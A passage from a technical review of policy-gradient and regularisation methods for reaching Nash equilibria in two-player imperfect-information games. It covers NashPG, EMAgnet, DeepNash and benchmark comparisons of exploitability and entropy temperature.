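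*NashPG* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that such resets converge in two-player zero-sum games if the players solve every round exactly. The proof uses the inequality that determined which equilibrium a reference selects. In each round, the divergence from any Nash equilibrium falls by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one. The total fall is limited, so the reference must eventually stop moving, which it can do only at a Nash equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate. With entropy, it also requires an equilibrium that gives every complete plan positive probability, and many games have none.

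Their practical algorithm, NashPG, maximises

(expected payoff) − τ × (average KL(π‖ρ) over the information sets visited),

using PPO, and resets ρ after a fixed number of updates. Yu and colleagues state that it has no convergence guarantee, because it replaces mixtures of complete plans with a policy for each information set and doesn't solve the rounds exactly.

#### Letting the reference trail

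EMAgnet, the method of Maidment and colleagues, moves the reference a little after every PPO update. If θ are the policy network's parameters and θ_ref those of the reference, then

θ_ref → (1 − β) θ_ref + β θ,

with β between 0.00001 and 0.1 in their tuning. For a table of softmax scores, this amounts to a geometric average of the policies, which Sokota and colleagues had used for small games. In a neural network, averaging parameters only approximates averaging policies. In the two-by-two game with a table of scores, a slow reference approaches the Nash equilibrium at a rate of about 0.99β at τ = 0.1 and 0.59β at τ = 1.

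EMAgnet also reverses the divergence, using the penalty τ KL(ρ‖π). The pull on the score of action a is then τ(ρₐ − πₐ), which doesn't vanish when the action becomes rare. If ρₐ is 0.5 and πₐ is 0.0001, the pull is 0.5τ, compared with 0.0009τ for an ordinary entropy bonus. This partly fixes the vanishing gradients of softmax policies.

DeepNash combined several of these ideas when it applied R-NaD to Stratego in 2022. Liu and colleagues put Stratego's game tree at about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, too many for any program to search completely. According to Maidment and colleagues, DeepNash moved gradually from one reference policy to the next and used averaged network parameters to approximate each round's solution.

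### The comparison on five large games

Rudolph and colleagues tested the long-held assumption that ordinary policy gradients are unsuitable for games with hidden information. They compared three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with R-NaD and with deep-learning versions of three game-theoretic methods. NFSP is based on fictitious play, which trains a best response to the average of past policies. PSRO is based on double oracle, which trains best responses to an equilibrium among the policies found so far. ESCHER is based on CFR, which minimises regret at each information set.

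The games were Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player, and versions of noughts and crosses and of three-by-three Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. Each board game had two variants. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in one variant and loses the turn in the other.

For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three runs each. They then repeated the best five settings with ten new runs each, so that lucky runs in the first stage couldn't inflate the results. The two stages totaled 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each and took more than 345,000 hours of processor time. They computed exploitability exactly, as half of NashConv, with the software described earlier.

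The three generic policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did badly in most games. In the variant of Hex where players lose turns, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of 1, the highest possible value, and only the best tenth reached 0.75 or less. Training each best response 20 times as long raised the cutoff for the best tenth to 0.93. For comparison, tabular CFR reached 0.001 after 512 iterations.

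The entropy coefficient, which plays the role of τ, strongly affected PPO's performance. Averaged over games, the best values were between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven widely used libraries range from 0 to 0.01, so earlier researchers who relied on them would have seen PPO perform worse than it could.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge most of the comparison's weaknesses. Four of the five games are similar, and each game-theoretic family has many newer variants. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The tuning slightly favoured policy gradients, because their default entropy coefficient of 0.05 came from earlier research on such games, while most other defaults came from the algorithms' published code. The random settings ranged from one eighth to eight times the default, so a method with a badly chosen default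 might never have reached a good value.

The policy-gradient runs also trained one network to play both sides, so the players shared parameters and were not fully independent learners. Success in self-play is therefore weaker evidence about separate agents that interact only through the game.

### Annealing against moving references

Maidment and colleagues compared EMAgnet with PPO under linear and power-law schedules. They tuned each method with 700 settings per game and ran the best one 24 times. They used three standard games and versions with a "forfeit" action that is worse than any ordinary outcome. In further "control" versions, a player must walk across a grid to choose an action and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time. The table gives mean exploitability, averaged over the two players.

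| Game | Linear schedule | Power-law schedule | EMAgnet, current policy | EMAgnet, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Same, with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Same, with control | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Kuhn poker with control | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Goofspiel with control | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

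In plain biased rock-paper-scissors, the differences are not statistically significant. The trailing reference helps most when the majority of action sequences are bad. In the control version, a player has four moves to reach a square four steps away, so a single wrong move means forfeiting. A strong pull towards uniform play makes the agent forfeit constantly. By the time the schedule has weakened the pull enough for the agent to stop forfeiting, the pull is too weak to keep it mixing between rock, paper and scissors, and the agent settles near a pure strategy. A trailing reference no longer pulls the agent towards forfeiting once the agent has learned to avoid it.

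The reference often played better than the current policy, so part of the gain may come from averaging rather than regularisation by the reference. EMAgnet's tuning also allowed an ordinary entropy bonus of up to 0.1, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the moving reference.

Yu and colleagues tested periodic resets in seven games, from Kuhn poker to two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, using 25 resets in most of them. NashPG usually ended with lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent at the same temperature, as the theory predicts for a method that removes the bias. In direct matches, it beat magnetic mirror descent by 0.111 per game in Hold'em, but its leads of 0.008 in Liar's Dice and 0.004 in Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero.

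They also asked why R-NaD had performed poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments even though it also uses resets. They kept its modified payoffs and resets but replaced its update rule, Neural Replicator Dynamics, with PPO. The change could worsen results in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but it closed much of the gap to NashPG in the larger games, so R-NaD's weakness in those games came mainly from its update rule.

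NashDreamer aims to reduce the number of real games needed for training. It learns a model of the game from recorded play and trains the agents, by default with R-NaD, on simulated games as well as real ones. In five benchmark games, it needed fewer real interactions than the same kind of learner without a model, mainly early in training. But the model needs data on both players' actions and observations, because without the opponent's actions it can't distinguish the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with some payoffs doubled, a model trained on only one player's actions became less accurate during training. Holeček and Lisý therefore train the players centrally and separate them only during play, so the learners are not independent during training.

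All these experiments use finite action sets. Yu and colleagues leave games with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle, to future work.

### Does exploitability follow the temperature?

Measured exploitability is U-shaped in the temperature τ, whereas it would fall almost to zero as τ decreased if learners always reached the regularised equilibrium. Yu and colleagues varied τ for NashPG, R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent in Kuhn and Leduc poker, and in both games exploitability was high at very low and very high temperatures. A value of 0.2 worked well for all three methods. Rudolph and colleagues found a best range of 0.05 to 0.2, which fits this pattern.

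The rise at high temperatures agrees with the theory. For magnetic mirror descent, it comes from the bias of the regularised equilibrium. For the two methods with resets, a high temperature mainly slows progress, as in the τ = 1 column of the table above, so training ends before the learners get close to equilibrium.

At low temperatures, the bias is small but the learners don't reach the regularised equilibrium. With a fixed step size, the overshoot can exceed the stabilising effect of the entropy bonus. Leal's Kuhn poker learners became unstable in the same way. Sampling noise has a similar effect, because the error it causes grows as τ falls. If noise explains the rise, smaller steps or larger batches should lower the best temperature.

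In the experiments of Rudolph and colleagues, the entropy coefficient also does not exactly match the temperature in the theory, because PPO divides the estimated advantages by their standard deviation before each update. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a coefficient of 0.1 acts like a temperature of 0.05. The standard deviation differs between games and changes during training, so the same coefficient can correspond to different temperatures.

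Neural networks add errors that don't depend on the temperature in any simple way, because updating the policy at one information set also changes it at others. Biased rock-paper-scissors has only three actions and one decision, and exact methods can solve it almost perfectly. Yet the best-tuned agents still had an exploitability of at least 0.24, even when their temperature fell during training. Most of this exploitability probably comes from sampling, the network or the optimiser.

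Tuning is the hardest of these influences to remove. Rudolph and colleagues and Maidment and colleagues both chose their settings by exact exploitability, which the learners could not have computed. Nobody can compute it in Hold'em or Battleship. For those games, Yu and colleagues used the temperature of 0.2 that had worked in Kuhn and Leduc poker, then tested the result against trained opponents, which give only a lower bound on exploitability.
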